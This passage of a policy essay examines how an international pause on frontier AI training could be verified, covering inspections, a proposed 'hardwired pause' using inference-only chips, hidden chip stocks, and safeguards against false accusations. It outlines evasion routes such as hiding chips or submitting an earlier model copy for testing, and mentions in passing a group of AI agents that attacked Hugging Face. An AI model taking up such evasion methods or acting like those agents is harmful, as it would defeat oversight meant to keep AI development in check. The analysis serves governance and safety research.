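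The provisional measure must also be easy to check. Inspectors need a lot of access to verify a ban on using one model for research. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that, as a last resort, states could disconnect their AI chips or turn off the power and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This protects secrets unusually well, because inspectors can see that a machine is off without learning what it was doing. It also stops every useful service those chips provided, so it would suit one suspicious data centre much better than a whole country.

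### What the hardwired pause would prevent

In early October 2026, a team of 26 researchers proposed building much of the verification into future chips. Their "hardwired pause", which might last ten years, would stop production of chips that can train new frontier models. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are impractical for training. These chips could also be designed to run only models that had passed agreed safety tests.

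*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, describes a plan that relies on a very narrow supply chain. The researchers explain that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and that ASML buys its mirrors from a single German company, Zeiss. A few governments could therefore control the supply of new training chips. The researchers assume that the United States and China both want a pause, but only if each can verify that the other has stopped.

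Existing chips are a harder problem. Krueger (2026) writes in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of them. Businesses leave long paper trails when they buy expensive equipment, partly because they claim it against tax. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, co-author William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, also points to how large a cheating effort would have to be. Training GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months and more than 100,000 chips, and he says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

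That is a strong argument that a secret run on the same scale is unlikely soon, but it weakens as training becomes more efficient. Suppose there are 20 million AI chips in the world and 0.1% stay hidden. Those 20,000 chips would need 20 to 30 months to repeat the GPT-6 Astra run. If efficiency tripled each year, then after two years they could do it in two to three months. The pause would probably slow such gains by leaving researchers fewer chips for experiments, but it would not end them. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that the length of the pause would depend on how fast training improves.

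| Source of the jump | Would the hardwired pause prevent it? |
|---|---|
| A much larger training run | Mostly, once governments control or retire the old chips |
| A model that trains its own successor | Mostly, for the same reason |
| A better algorithm on existing training chips | No, unless inspectors find those chips and monitor their use |
| A model that a company finished before the pause and kept secret | No, if the company still has unmonitored chips to run it on |
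| Better prompts, longer reasoning or larger groups of agents | No |

*How to Catch a GPU* investigates how far governments can enforce such policies. *Is a pause enforceable*, a post introducing the paper, asks whether every policy has a breakdown point, a training-run size below which governments can no longer enforce it. For the hardwired pause, this point would depend on how many training chips remained hidden. Governments would almost certainly be unable to enforce the pause against a jump that needed only a few hundred chips.

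Inference-only chips could even make some jumps larger. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes an early example, the HC1 from the Toronto start-up Taalas, which has the weights of a small Meta model built into its circuits. Taalas says the HC1 produces text 74 times as fast as Nvidia's H200. If similar chips could run frontier models, a developer could have its models reason for much longer or run far larger groups of agents than the one that attacked Hugging Face.

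The HC1 also has room for adapters, small additions that change how the built-in model behaves. Under an agreement, each adapter would therefore need approval, as well as the original model.

The hardwired pause is also too slow to be an emergency measure by itself. Stopping production of training chips would not affect those already in data centres, which would take time to replace. Governments would need the other verification layers in the meantime, and Fithian acknowledges that the tools are still in development. But if governments had adopted the pause before a jump, other countries would find it much harder to train a similar model.

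In the English version of their article in Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues write that the companies that own today's frontier models could become privileged monopolists unless regulators intervene. They suggest international research centres where scientists could still use training chips for declared, open work. Those centres would need their own trigger, since they would be the most likely legal source of a capability jump.

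### Hidden jumps and false accusations

A government that has made a jump could gain much by hiding it. Anthropic warned, in an article quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), that training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and that whoever continued during a pause could take the lead. Fithian's figures suggest that very large runs are still hard to hide. A developer might find it easier to declare the run and hide the result, for instance by submitting an earlier copy of the model for testing. Inspectors could reduce that risk by recording hashes of the model throughout training and choosing which copies to test.

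A state could also refuse to let inspectors in. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation, and that in nuclear non-proliferation other states may presume that a state that refuses is hiding something worse. Without such a rule, states could easily block inspections like the challenge inspections in MIRI's draft treaty. The rule would be fairer if a state with a genuine military secret had an alternative, such as switching off the chips at the site while inspectors watched.

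A government that is behind in AI could also falsely accuse the leading state of meeting a trigger, either to slow it down or to get inspectors into its laboratories. Intelligence evidence makes this easier because the accuser can refuse to show how it knows something.

Adding layers of verification involves the same trade-off as adding indicators. Suppose each of the six layers has a 40% chance of catching a real violation and a 5% chance of wrongly flagging an innocent state, and that the layers' errors are independent.

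| Rule for finding a violation | Chance of catching a real one | Chance of accusing an innocent state |
|---|---|---|
| One particular layer raises an alarm | 40% | 5% |
| Any of the six raises an alarm | 95% | 26% |
| At least two of the six raise an alarm | 77% | 3% |

An agreement could use both of the last two rules. One alarm would lead to an inspection and an order to preserve records, but the developer would have to stop using the model only after a second alarm. The errors would not be fully independent. A government that frightened its citizens into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, so the second alarm should come from a different kind of layer.

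Baker and colleagues propose other safeguards against abuse. Governments would limit verification to large-scale computing, use methods that protect confidential data, and keep whistleblowers' reports private and narrow in scope. They would also take special care with chip features that can enforce an agreement as well as verify compliance. If one government could remotely disable another's AI chips, it could shut down hospitals and businesses based on a false claim. Several parties should therefore have to approve any remote shutdown.

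A deposit could also discourage false accusations. The accuser would pay it when asking for a provisional pause and lose it if inspectors found that the accuser had invented or knowingly distorted the evidence. An accuser who made an honest mistake should get the full deposit back, because otherwise governments would wait for proof before reporting a jump.
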